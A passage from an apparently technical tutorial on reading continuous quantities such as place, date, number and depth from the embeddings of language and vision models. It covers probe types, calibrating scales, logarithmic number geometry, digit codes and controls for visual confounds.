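The same question applies to the best-known probes for continuous quantities, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for places and dates in Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark compared these with nonlinear probes, small networks with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² on new names for the largest model.

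| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

They took the near tie as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that these quantities "are linearly decodable". Only the weaker claim follows, because a nonlinear probe could raise R² by just 0.02 on the half circle and would not raise it at all for the tuned units.

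They also tested whether the model might know only which country each place is in, since a probe could then draw a map by putting every place in the middle of its country. They left whole countries out of the probe's training data in turn. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, with 0.5 as chance. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than chance. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. When they left out whole centuries of historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

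A theory of linear readout helps explain why linear decodability is such a weak condition. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, consider *P* amounts and *N* units. The embeddings for each amount form a cloud, because other properties of the input vary. A readout *w* succeeds if

|w·x − y| ≤ ε

for every point *x* in every cloud, where *y* is the amount and ε the allowed error. The *regression capacity* is the largest ratio P/N at which a successful readout still exists.

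If every cloud is a single random point and no error is allowed, the capacity is 1, so Cacioli's regression on 4,096 entries could have fitted its 26 numbers perfectly even if their embeddings had no order. Capacity is lower when the clouds are wider or extend in more dimensions. In recordings from monkeys, capacity for an object's size and position was higher in a middle visual area than in the raw pixels, and higher still in a later area. Gurnee and Tegmark had more names than embedding entries and tested on new names, so the single-point case can't explain their scores. But the theory doesn't require the centres of the clouds to lie on a line.

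To recover the shape, Modell changed what the probe has to predict. An ordinary probe predicts the year. Modell's *Manifold Probe* searches for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, fitting the function *f* and the probe together by minimising

Σ (f(qᵢ) − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(q)² dq

The last term penalises wiggly functions. *f* must also have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would always win. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then regresses the embeddings on these functions to find the direction *u* that belongs to each. Together they give the curve:

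φ(q) = u₁f₁(q) + u₂f₂(q) + …

For the half circle, the method would find the steadily rising function −cos 18°q and the hump sin 18°q, which together redraw the arc.

Modell applied this to 29,503 songs, films and books in a smaller Llama-2 model, using half of them for testing. The best function was almost exactly the year, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's result. But combinations of the top five functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This couldn't happen if the years lay on a straight line, because a weighted sum of the line's coordinates would only rise or only fall as the year increased. For places in the United States, the best function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. At some layers, adding points from the date curve to the embeddings also shifted the release years the model gave towards the chosen year.

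The method needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. It also assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the embedding, which is doubtful for release dates, because musical genres and film styles change over time.

### Four checks for the shape

The three toy codes show how the checks can give conflicting results. Each code represents the amounts 0 to 10, and the tuned code has an extra unit beyond each end of the range.

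| Check | Straight line | Half circle | Tuned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the best linear probe | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| R² of the best nonlinear probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest error of the linear probe | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Distance between the ends, divided by length of the path | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If a nonlinear probe predicts the quantity much better than a linear one on held-out inputs, the linear probe misses information. Similar performance doesn't mean that the embeddings form a line. For a quantity that repeats, both probes need cosine and sine as their targets.

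**Plotting the linear probe's errors against the quantity can reveal a bend.** A good fit should give random scatter around zero. A wave, like the one in the half-circle table, points to a bend that the probe can't correct. The bend may have only a small effect on the overall score. *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation* (Lutterbach, 2026) corrected for curvature within each neighbourhood of galaxy embeddings and raised local R² by only 0.006 to 0.010. The plot can also be flat when there is a bend, as it is for the tuned units.

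One way to check whether the path bends is to average the embeddings at each amount, then compare the straight distance between the first and last averages with the length of the path through all of them. This needs enough inputs at each amount, because random errors in the averages make even a straight path look longer. Averages can also hide separate clusters within one amount, so a plot of the individual embeddings is needed too.

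Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare shapes more formally in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. For each candidate shape, such as a line, a semicircle or a circle, they calculate how far apart the amounts would be if they lay on that shape. They then look for a linear projection of the embeddings that reproduces these distances and score it on left-out inputs. In three language models, calendar dates fitted a circle best, but fitted separate clusters best when the prompt asked about seasons. The scores for different shapes are often close, so Tiblias and colleagues repeat the comparison on many splits of the data and test whether the differences are significant.

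**Counting the dimensions that the average embeddings need** can help show whether a quantity lies on a line. In three language models, Bassi and Tomar (2026), *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found that one component held more than 90% of the variance for the column of a table and the nesting depth of brackets, while the sizes of numbers needed four or five. But a count of one doesn't guarantee an ordered line. In one of the models, the average embedding for depth 0 was far from the rest, while those for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. A single component can then reach 90% mostly by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets". Repeating the count without the amount farthest from the rest would show whether the others still spread out in order.

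## Set the zero, the unit and the form of the scale

Once the shape of the path is clear, the researcher calibrates the scale by choosing a function *g* that converts each coordinate *s* into an estimated amount, q̂ = g(s). This requires deciding which coordinate corresponds to a zero amount, what distance along the axis corresponds to one unit, and whether *g* is a straight line, a logarithm or some other curve.

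### A zero and a unit without counting

Kondapaneni and Perona calibrated the "put" and "take" network without using the number of objects in any picture. They took the cluster of empty pictures, which is easy to recognise because it is a single point, as the zero, and the distance from there to the cluster of one-object pictures as the unit. With s₀ and s₁ as the coordinates of the two clusters, the estimate for a picture at *s* is

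n̂ = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

If zero is at 2.0 and one is at 3.5, the unit is 1.5, and a picture at 17.0 reads (17.0 − 2.0)/1.5 = 10. Kondapaneni and Perona suggest that a learner could find the unit by noticing how far one of its own "put" actions moves the embedding.

For pictures of up to 30 objects, the estimates were within 10 to 15% of the true count. They were usually too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects. This is a good result for a unit taken from the first step of a thirty-step scale, because any error in that step affects every estimate. If the researcher measures the unit as 1.425 instead of 1.5, the estimate is 10.5 for the picture of 10 objects and 31.6 for a picture of 30, both about 5% too high. An error in the zero can have a larger effect because it also changes the unit. With the zero at 2.15, the unit shrinks to 1.35 and the estimate for the picture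 of 10 becomes 11.

A longer baseline makes the unit less sensitive to errors. If the researcher uses a picture known to contain ten objects instead of the one-object cluster, an error of 0.075 in the picture's coordinate changes the unit by only 0.5%. This requires one label and still assumes that every object adds the same distance.

A shortfall that grows with the count can come from a unit that is too long or from a scale that bends. If the unit is 10% too long, the reading is about one too low for 10 objects and about three too low for 30, so the percentage stays the same. If the scale bends, the percentage grows too. The network's readings for the pictures of 14, 16 and 18 objects were 8%, 12% and 8% too low, which shows no trend, but three pictures over such a narrow range aren't enough to identify the cause.

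Fitting a power function, n̂ = cn^β, separates the effect of a wrong unit, which changes *c*, from that of a bend in the scale, which changes β. Kondapaneni and Perona fitted power functions to seven retrained networks and compared them with human judgements. The psychologist Lester Krueger had found a power of 0.83 ± 0.2 for people looking at pictures of 20 to 400 objects. With a power of 0.83, doubling the number of objects multiplies the estimate by 2^0.83 ≈ 1.78, so someone who judges 50 dots to be 40 would judge 100 dots to be about 71.

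The network seems to compress less than this. If one object gives a reading of 1, a power of 0.83 would give 16.8 for 30 objects, which is 44% too low. A reading 15% too low at 30 objects corresponds to a power of about 0.95. That power is within Krueger's range of 0.63 to 1.03, but the range also includes perfectly proportional judgement, so falling within it is weak evidence that the network underestimates for the same reason people do.

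### Five calibration functions

Researchers with some labelled inputs can do more than measure one step. The options differ mostly in how much they assume about the axis.

| Calibration | Labelled amounts needed | Assumption | Outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point | Two | Equal amounts take equal steps | Continues the line |
| Linear, q = a + bs | At least two, more if coordinates are noisy | Equal amounts take equal steps | Continues the line, and can give negative amounts |
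| Logarithmic, ln q = a + bs | At least two, far apart in ratio | Equal ratios take equal steps | Grows exponentially |
| Power, q = c(s − s₀)^p | At least two, plus the zero | Each doubling multiplies the distance from zero by the same factor | Continues the curve |
| Monotone (isotonic) | Many, throughout the range | The order is right | Usually stays at the last fitted amount |

*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. It sorts the labelled inputs by coordinate and, wherever the amounts go down, replaces them with their average. If four pictures in coordinate order contain 1, 3, 2 and 4 objects, the fitted amounts are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

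Suppose a toy axis follows the human power function exactly, so that a picture of *n* objects has the coordinate n^0.83. The two-point rule uses the empty picture and the picture of one object. The other calibrations use one picture for each count from 1 to 10, and the power function also uses the zero. The calibrations then estimate counts inside and outside that range.

| True count | Two-point | Linear | Logarithmic | Power | Isotonic |
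|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 86 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 503 | 30 | 10 |

The straight line is within 0.3 of the true count from 1 to 10, so a test inside that range would barely reveal the bend, but at 30 the line is more than four objects too low. The logarithmic calibration fits only moderately well inside the range and is wildly wrong outside it. If the axis were logarithmic, the straight line would give 13 for 30 objects. The power function fits best here only because the example uses a power scale. To choose between forms on real data, the researcher should fit each one to the middle of the range and compare their errors on labelled amounts above and below it. A logarithmic scale also cannot represent zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

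### Error bars for a single reading

Pictures with the same number of objects don't all have the same coordinate. If their coordinates have a standard deviation of σ_s, dividing by the unit *u* gives the uncertainty in objects. The unit is uncertain too. For the two-point rule, with the zero known exactly, the two sources combine as

σ_n = √(σ_s² + n²σ₁²) / u

where σ₁ is the uncertainty in the coordinate of one object. Take a reading of 10 with u = 1.5 and σ_s = 0.9, and suppose that pictures of one object vary with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the researcher measured the unit with a single picture, σ₁ is 0.18 and the reading is 10 ± 1.3. Averaging 150 pictures of one object reduces σ₁ to 0.015 and the error bar to ± 0.6. Beyond that, more calibration pictures hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the picture being read.

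On a curved scale, the local slope takes the place of the unit. If s = k ln n, the slope is k/n, so a fixed error in the coordinate becomes a fixed percentage of the amount. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a written number from a language model's embedding of it. For Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% of the true number in simple made-up questions and 19% in scientific papers. They suspect that numbers play more varied roles in papers and that the model may represent these roles in different directions. Even on the made-up questions, comparing two readings was no better than guessing at telling which number was larger when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

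Regression also adds a bias, because a line fitted to predict amounts from noisy coordinates gives estimates that are too close to the average of the calibration set. If noise accounts for a fifth of the coordinates' variance, the estimate for a picture with 10 more objects than average will typically be only 8 above average. Fitting the coordinate as a function of the amount and then inverting the line removes this bias but makes the estimates more scattered.

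*Conformal prediction* gives error bars without a formula for the noise. The researcher calibrates the axis, reads 99 new labelled pictures, and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest error, added to and subtracted from a new reading, gives a range that contains the true amount at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the new picture comes from the same source as the 99. It applies to all pictures taken together, so if errors grow with the count, the range can be too wide for a picture of 3 objects and too narrow for one of 30. Sorting percentage errors instead often corrects this.

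### Recalibrating when the inputs change

A change in lighting, wording or drawing style can shift and stretch the coordinates without changing their order. If the empty picture moves from 2.0 to 3.0 and a picture of ten objects moves from 17.0 to 15.0, the old rule gives a count of 8.7 for the ten objects. These two known pictures can be used to correct the rule, with a new zero of 3.0 and a new unit of 1.2. A straight line fits any two points, so a third picture is needed to check that the scale is still linear. A picture of five objects should now be at 9.0, and if it is at 11.0, the form of the scale has changed as well.

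Yuchi and colleagues found that a change of notation alone could make a probe much less accurate. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², and a probe fitted to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. One probe fitted to both exceeded 0.998, so a shared linear readout existed, but examples in one notation weren't enough to find it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a small Llama model. Probes fitted to arithmetic expressions did poorly on numbers in ordinary sentences, while those fitted to ordinary sentences worked on both. Calibration examples should therefore include the kinds of input the researcher will later need to read.

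People may need recalibrating too, because adapting to many dots changes how numerous the next set appears. Kondapaneni and Perona argue that adaptation should affect estimates of large numbers, which need calibration, but not the instant recognition of small ones, and they cite experiments on human vision that support this.

### Weber's law and compressed scales

Telling 100 objects from 120 is about as hard as telling 10 from 12. *Weber's law* describes this pattern: the smallest noticeable change is a constant share of the starting amount,

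ΔS / S = k

where *k* is the *Weber fraction*, 0.2 in this example. *The Sense of Number in Fish*, a review of research on animals, attributes a sense of number that follows this law to mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish.

A logarithmic scale would explain this dependence on ratio. Suppose an observer notices a difference when two coordinates are at least *d* apart. If the coordinate is s = c ln n, the observer notices a change from *n* to *n′* objects when c ln(n′/n) ≥ d, which depends only on the ratio. But an evenly spaced scale gives the same result if the noise grows in proportion to the number. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) explains that either mechanism makes large numbers overlap more on a mental number line. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't show whether the scale is logarithmic, so we use the average coordinate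 at each amount. In the "put" and "take" network, these averages are close to proportional to the amount, and the readings scatter more at high counts.

The *efficient-coding* argument offers a reason for a scale to be logarithmic. An encoder that can distinguish only a limited number of levels conveys the most information if it uses every level equally often. It should therefore give more of the scale to common amounts than to rare ones, so that the slope of the scale at *n* is proportional to how often *n* occurs, p(n). If small numbers are more common than large ones according to p(n) ∝ 1/n, then

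s(n) = ∫ dn/n = ln n + constant

and each doubling gets the same length of scale.

Cacioli checked whether written numbers meet this condition by extracting about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 from 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n because a fuller version of the theory gives approximately logarithmic scales for exponents from 0.5 to 1.5. The simple version above instead gives a scale proportional to n^0.23, on which the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 2.8 times the distance from 1 to 10, whereas the two would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

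### Logarithmic distances between written numbers

Cacioli then tested language models for logarithmic spacing, with hypotheses registered in advance. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after registration and used the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, for a further comparison.

Cacioli gave the models 26 numbers, each in five simple sentences, such as one stating that the number is a quantity. The numbers were 1 to 9, 15, and round numbers from 10 to 1,000. Cacioli also used 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For each amount, Cacioli averaged the embeddings over the five sentences, then measured how far apart each pair of averages was. The numbers gave 325 pairs.

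Three rules competed to predict the distance between the embeddings of *m* and *n*:

- linear: d = a + b|m − n|
- logarithmic: d = a + b|ln m − ln n|
- power: d = a + b|m^β − n^β|

Under the linear rule, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 90 and 100, but under the logarithmic rule they are as far apart as 50 and 100. Cacioli also used rank correlation to compare the order of the distances with the order each rule predicts, and tested these correlations by shuffling the amounts 10,000 times.

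The logarithmic rule beat the linear one in all 96 combinations of the two main models, three types of amount and the 16 layers in the upper half of each model. Straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between embeddings, gave the same result. In Llama's best layers for numbers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic rule and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. For durations, the power rule beat the logarithmic one in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's. The logarithmic rule also beat the linear one in every layer tested in Qwen, though the fit was looser.

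For numbers, the best power β was about 0.01 in all three models. The embeddings can still differ greatly, because *b* can be as large as necessary. As β approaches 0, (n^β − 1)/β approaches ln n, so a power of 0.01 is almost exactly logarithmic. Cacioli contrasts this with powers of 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shock in human perception, and suggests that the models compress more because they have no biological limits. However, the fitting procedure may not have been allowed to go below 0.01, which would explain why all three models gave the same value.

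Cacioli's controls make it unlikely that word frequency or digit count alone explains the gradient. Nouns matched to the numbers by frequency showed no comparable gradient. In a joint analysis, the logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances. Digit count, which might also produce a gradient because it is roughly a rounded logarithm, accounted for only 8 to 15%.

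Distances between embeddings can follow a logarithmic rule without a single logarithmic axis, because embeddings on a curve through many dimensions can also move further apart as the ratio between the numbers grows. Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers from ordinary web text by order of magnitude, plotted the averages, and found no clear progression. Their probes for order of magnitude reached an R² above 0.93 on training examples but only 0.54 to 0.69 on new ones. Cacioli used a few numbers in fixed sentences, which are much easier to arrange neatly than numbers in real text. Similarly, Yuchi and colleagues' readings were far more precise on made-up questions than on scientific papers.

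### A weak link between the distances and the models' answers

If a model used this logarithmic geometry to compare amounts, its accuracy should rise as the ratio between them grows. Cacioli tested this with numbers written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that the models couldn't just compare digits. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at a ratio of 3. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers, and its Weber fraction was 0.53.

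Both main models performed at chance on durations and distances, despite having logarithmic geometry for both. Cacioli takes this as evidence that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. But the questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so a model that could compare amounts could still fail at converting the units. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with a single unit if the embeddings depended on the unit. They did, but Cacioli didn't run the repeat.

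Mistral's results also depended on the prompt. It scored 50% on one set of comparisons between ordinary digits because it favoured one answer position, but both main models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in the intervention experiment. The Llama model without instruction training scored 50% on the number-word task, although its geometry was as logarithmic as the trained version's. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap with mixed notations. Linear classifiers applied to the embeddings of seven open models picked the larger of two numbers 93 to 99% of the time, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time.

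Cacioli also intervened on the embeddings, using ridge regression to find a direction for the logarithm of the number and then pushing embeddings along it by four different amounts while the model compared pairs. Ten random directions served as controls. With ordinary digits, the models were too accurate for the pushes to change much, so Cacioli repeated the experiment with the number-word questions.

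| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions | Response to larger pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times | Steady change |
| Llama, layer 23 | 1.22 times | Flat |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times | Steady change |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 2.29 times | Flat |

The logarithmic pattern is strongest in the later layers. In Llama's layer 5, the push changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.007 for random directions. In layer 23, it had almost no effect beyond that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry aren't the ones the model uses for comparison.

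The evidence for this reversal is modest. The largest effect is under three percentage points, and Mistral's two layers differ much less in specificity than Llama's. Cacioli's paper also gives two values for the average change in Llama's layer 23, 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, and only the second fits the reported ratio of 1.22. The direction came from the regression that fitted 26 examples with 4,096 weights, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The later layers may use one of those, or several directions together.

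### Linear, per-digit and periodic codes

Other researchers have described number embeddings as linear, as a set of separate digits, or as a mixture of waves. Cacioli argues that they were studying the same representation with different methods. This explanation fits the linear account well, but the other two less well.

The conflict between "linear" and "logarithmic" is mostly a difference in wording. In all their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used probes that predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number, although Cacioli describes their result as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one. When they conclude that language models encode numbers linearly, they mean that a weighted sum of the embedding's entries gives the logarithm, which is what a logarithmic axis would produce.

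The method affects how compressed the axis looks. AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the coordinates of numbers around successive powers of ten and measured the factor by which successive gaps between these averages grew. A growth factor of 10 means even spacing, 1 means logarithmic spacing, and anything below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. The table omits Llama-3.1-8B because its first principal component didn't put the numbers in order.

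| Model | First principal component | Partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The label-free component gives a fairer picture of the spacing, because partial least squares fits the axis to its labels. But the random letter strings also formed compressed lines in Pythia and Mistral, with growth factors of 0.53 and 0.60, so length could account for part of the compression in the numbers too.

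The per-digit account is a more serious rival. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time for the units digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. A model that relied on overall size should be much more accurate when the hundreds digit differs.

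Levy and Geva then fitted a separate circular probe to each digit, with 0 to 9 spaced around a circle. On numbers not used in the fit, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Placing the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. They flipped single digits to the opposite side of their circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama then produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers were at least close. Intervening along a linear direction for size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

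Some of Zhu and colleagues' results fit this account. In Mistral, which reads numbers digit by digit, they replaced the embedding of the 5 in 5678 + 1234 with one from a 9, and the answer changed from 6912 to 10912, the correct answer to 9678 + 1234. Pushing later embeddings along their linear direction raised the answer in up to 73% of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so this shows control over whether the answer rises, but not over its exact size.

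The periodic account generalises the digit circles, since the circle for the units digit is a pair of waves with period 10. Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a probe built from waves of many periods to read numbers almost perfectly from the first embeddings of several models, though one, OLMo 2 32B, didn't follow the pattern. Štefánik and colleagues extended this to later layers and ordinary sentences. Their wave-based probes usually had over 90% accuracy in identifying the exact value of held-out numbers below 1,000, and most of the failures were in the first and last layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* also reports a circular layout of digits in deeper layers, where linear probes did poorly.

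A visible wave doesn't prove that a model can tell the digits apart. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a simple list of how often each number occurs in text. It also compared two small models trained on the same data, a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit was at chance on it and scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The wave shows that the average embeddings for the ten last digits differ. For the probe to work, the groups of individual embeddings around those averages must also not overlap.

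One embedding can contain a logarithmic axis and a digit circle at the same time. Suppose a toy model gives the number *n* the embedding

(3 log₁₀ n, cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10)

A linear probe reads the logarithm from the first entry, and a circular probe reads the last digit from the other two. Multiples of ten all have the same last two entries, so the distances between them follow the logarithmic rule exactly. But 41 is seven times as far from 46 as from 51, because 41 and 51 share a last digit.

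Cacioli's data could hardly have revealed this circle, because 16 of the 26 numbers end in 0. The study controlled for how many digits each number has, but Levy and Geva's account concerns which digits it has. Cacioli also planned to search for waves only if the three distance rules fitted very badly, which they never did. Waves could still be present in the variance that a good logarithmic fit leaves unexplained. The study therefore gives good evidence for a broad logarithmic trend across the numbers it used, but doesn't show that digits or waves are unimportant between those numbers.

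The choice of calibration depends on the precision required. A logarithmic function of a linear reading can give the approximate size of a written number, with an error expressed as a percentage. The researcher should fit this function on numbers that aren't round. Circular or wave-based probes have been much better than linear ones at recovering the exact number.

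## Rule out confounds and readings any rich network would give

A calibrated axis can give accurate counts on test pictures while tracking a confound, such as covered area, instead of number. It may also give accurate counts when the network has learned nothing about number, because a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough embedding. We can check for the first problem with different pictures and for the second by comparing the network with an untrained one.

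### Brightness, covered area and envelope

In a picture of *n* bright squares with sides of length *a* on a black background, the squares cover an area of na², and their edges have a total length of 4na. The picture's average brightness is proportional to the covered area times the contrast. The *envelope*, or convex hull, is the smallest outline without dents that encloses all the objects. It grows quickly with the first few scattered objects and more slowly once they reach the picture's borders.

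If the squares keep their size, all of these rise with *n*. A researcher can hold one of them fixed, but then others change, as they do here when *n* goes from 4 to 16.

| Held fixed | Side of a square | Covered area | Total edge length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a square | Same | 4 times | 4 times |
| Covered area | Half | Same | 2 times |
| Total edge length | A quarter | A quarter | Same |

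*Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* reports an example from a common brain-scanning design. When total area was held constant, the area of a single item correlated at −0.89 with the logarithm of the number of items.

The same problem affects current tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed seven such models pictures of 1 to 100 objects. When they fixed the total area the objects covered at 250,000 pixels, the accuracy of the three weakest models rose from 20% to 32%. With the area fixed, the size of an object reveals the number, and a few large objects may be easier to see, so the models may not have counted any better.

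Fu, Li and colleagues also fitted probes to every layer and concluded that number becomes linearly readable early in the vision part of the models. But the dots in the pictures they used for this were of constant size, which makes covered area exactly proportional to number, so a probe that read only area would have done equally well.

### Close comparisons in the "put" and "take" network

Kondapaneni and Perona used the natural variation among Model B's pictures, which can differ in brightness, summed area and envelope even when they have the same number of squares. They compared reference pictures of 3, 9, 16 and 24 objects with pictures that had one or two objects more or fewer. Mistakes are common when the numbers are this close, which makes a bias easier to see.

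They held both numbers constant, for example at 16 and 18, and sorted the comparisons by the difference in brightness between the two pictures. If the network relied on brightness, it should do well when the picture of 18 is brighter and badly when that picture is dimmer. They repeated this for summed area and envelope. Most of the accuracy curves were close to flat. A few sloped slightly, some in the opposite direction from what a confound would produce.

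They also show sets of three pictures in which one property runs against number. The percentages are relative to the picture of 16.

| Property | Picture of 14 | Picture of 18 | Readings for 14, 16 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +41% | −31% | 12.8, 14.0, 16.6 |
| Summed area | +13% | −29% | 13.2, 14.4, 15.6 |
| Envelope | +20% | −27% | 13.2, 15.3, 16.4 |

The readings are in the right order in all three sets. The summed-area set is also evidence against total edge length as an explanation, which Kondapaneni and Perona didn't test. If the mix of sizes is similar in the three pictures, the picture of 18 has roughly 10% less edge than the picture of 16, but its reading is higher.

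The controls are reported as plots, with no estimate of how large a bias they could have missed. The range of variation also shrinks as objects are added, because differences between squares average out. At 3 objects, brightness could differ several-fold between the two pictures, but at 24 the plotted differences run only from roughly −30% to +60%. Testing each property separately can also miss a reading that depends on several together. Kondapaneni and Perona add that the literature still lacks a principled analysis of the information in pictures of objects.

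### Estimating the bias with regression

A regression can show how much a reading depends on each property. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, generated pictures of dots from three properties that can vary independently. These are number; Size, which combines the area of one dot with the total area; and Spacing, which combines the area of the field with the room around each dot. For an axis, the regression would be

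s = b₀ + b₁ ln n + b₂ ln Size + b₃ ln Spacing

If the coordinate depends only on number, b₂ and b₃ are zero. The ratio of b₂ to b₁ measures how strongly size biases the coordinate.

This arrangement also shows which confound is hardest to separate from number. Define Size as the area of one item times the total area. For squares, that is a² × na² = na⁴, so a = (Size/n)^¼ and the total edge length is proportional to

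na = n^¾ × Size^¼

The logarithm of total perimeter weights log number three times as heavily as log Size, so its direction is only 18° from number's. Total area equals n^½ × Size^½, so its direction is 45° from number's.

Testolin and colleagues asked 40 people which of two pictures had more dots, then gave the same task to 144 networks. The networks had first learned to model pictures of dots without labels, and a linear classifier on top made the choice. The table shows how far each property was from the direction that best described the choices.

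| Observer | Angle to number | Angle to total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass through the pictures | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

The barely trained networks were closer to judging perimeter than number. With more training, they came closer to pure number than people did. Only 5 of the 40 people showed no bias from Size or Spacing. *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation* reports a similar bias in people, who gave higher estimates for sets of 12 to 44 dots when the envelope was larger or the total surface smaller, although no single property predicted number in the experiment. An axis can therefore have a small bias and still give a reading as good as a person's, but the researcher should report the size of the bias.

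### Depth when size and height don't predict it

Another way to deal with a confound is to choose training examples so that it can't help predict the property. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, did this for distance from the camera. Nearby objects tend to look larger and sit lower in a photograph. In their pairs of objects from real photographs, the lower object was closer in 76% of the pairs that differed clearly in vertical position, and the larger object was closer in 58% of the pairs that differed clearly in size.

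They rendered scenes with two objects whose depth, apparent size and height they could set separately. In the scenes for fitting the probe, the closer object was equally often the larger or the smaller one, and equally often the higher or the lower one. For each object, they averaged the embeddings of the image patches it covers, then subtracted one average from the other:

d = c_A − c_B

A linear classifier predicted from *d* which object was closer. The reading is therefore ordinal, with no distance in metres.

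In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the probe was more than 97% accurate at every layer of the language part. On photographs, its accuracy ranged from 83% to 92% across layers. Zou and Marttinen also checked whether the probe had merely learned that cups are usually closer than sofas. On photographs with category pairs missing from its training examples, it scored 84.4%, compared with 84.5% overall.

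Balancing the scenes stops height from predicting depth, but the coordinate may still respond to height. In the toy network where brightness leaked into the count, the four pictures were balanced too, and a bright picture of one object still had a higher coordinate than a dim picture of three. Zou and Marttinen's test with grey images suggests a similar leak. They took scenes where the closer object was the higher one, contrary to the usual pattern, replaced the picture with plain grey, and read the same patch positions, so position was almost the only information left. For another model, Gemma-4-12B, accuracy fell from 99% to 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the reading usually placed the lower object closer. With the real picture present, the depth signal outweighed this effect of position.

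Shading, fog and the pattern of the floor also vary with depth, and Zou and Marttinen deliberately left them in. Their result rules out apparent size and height as the main source of the reading, but not these other visual cues, which people also use to judge depth.

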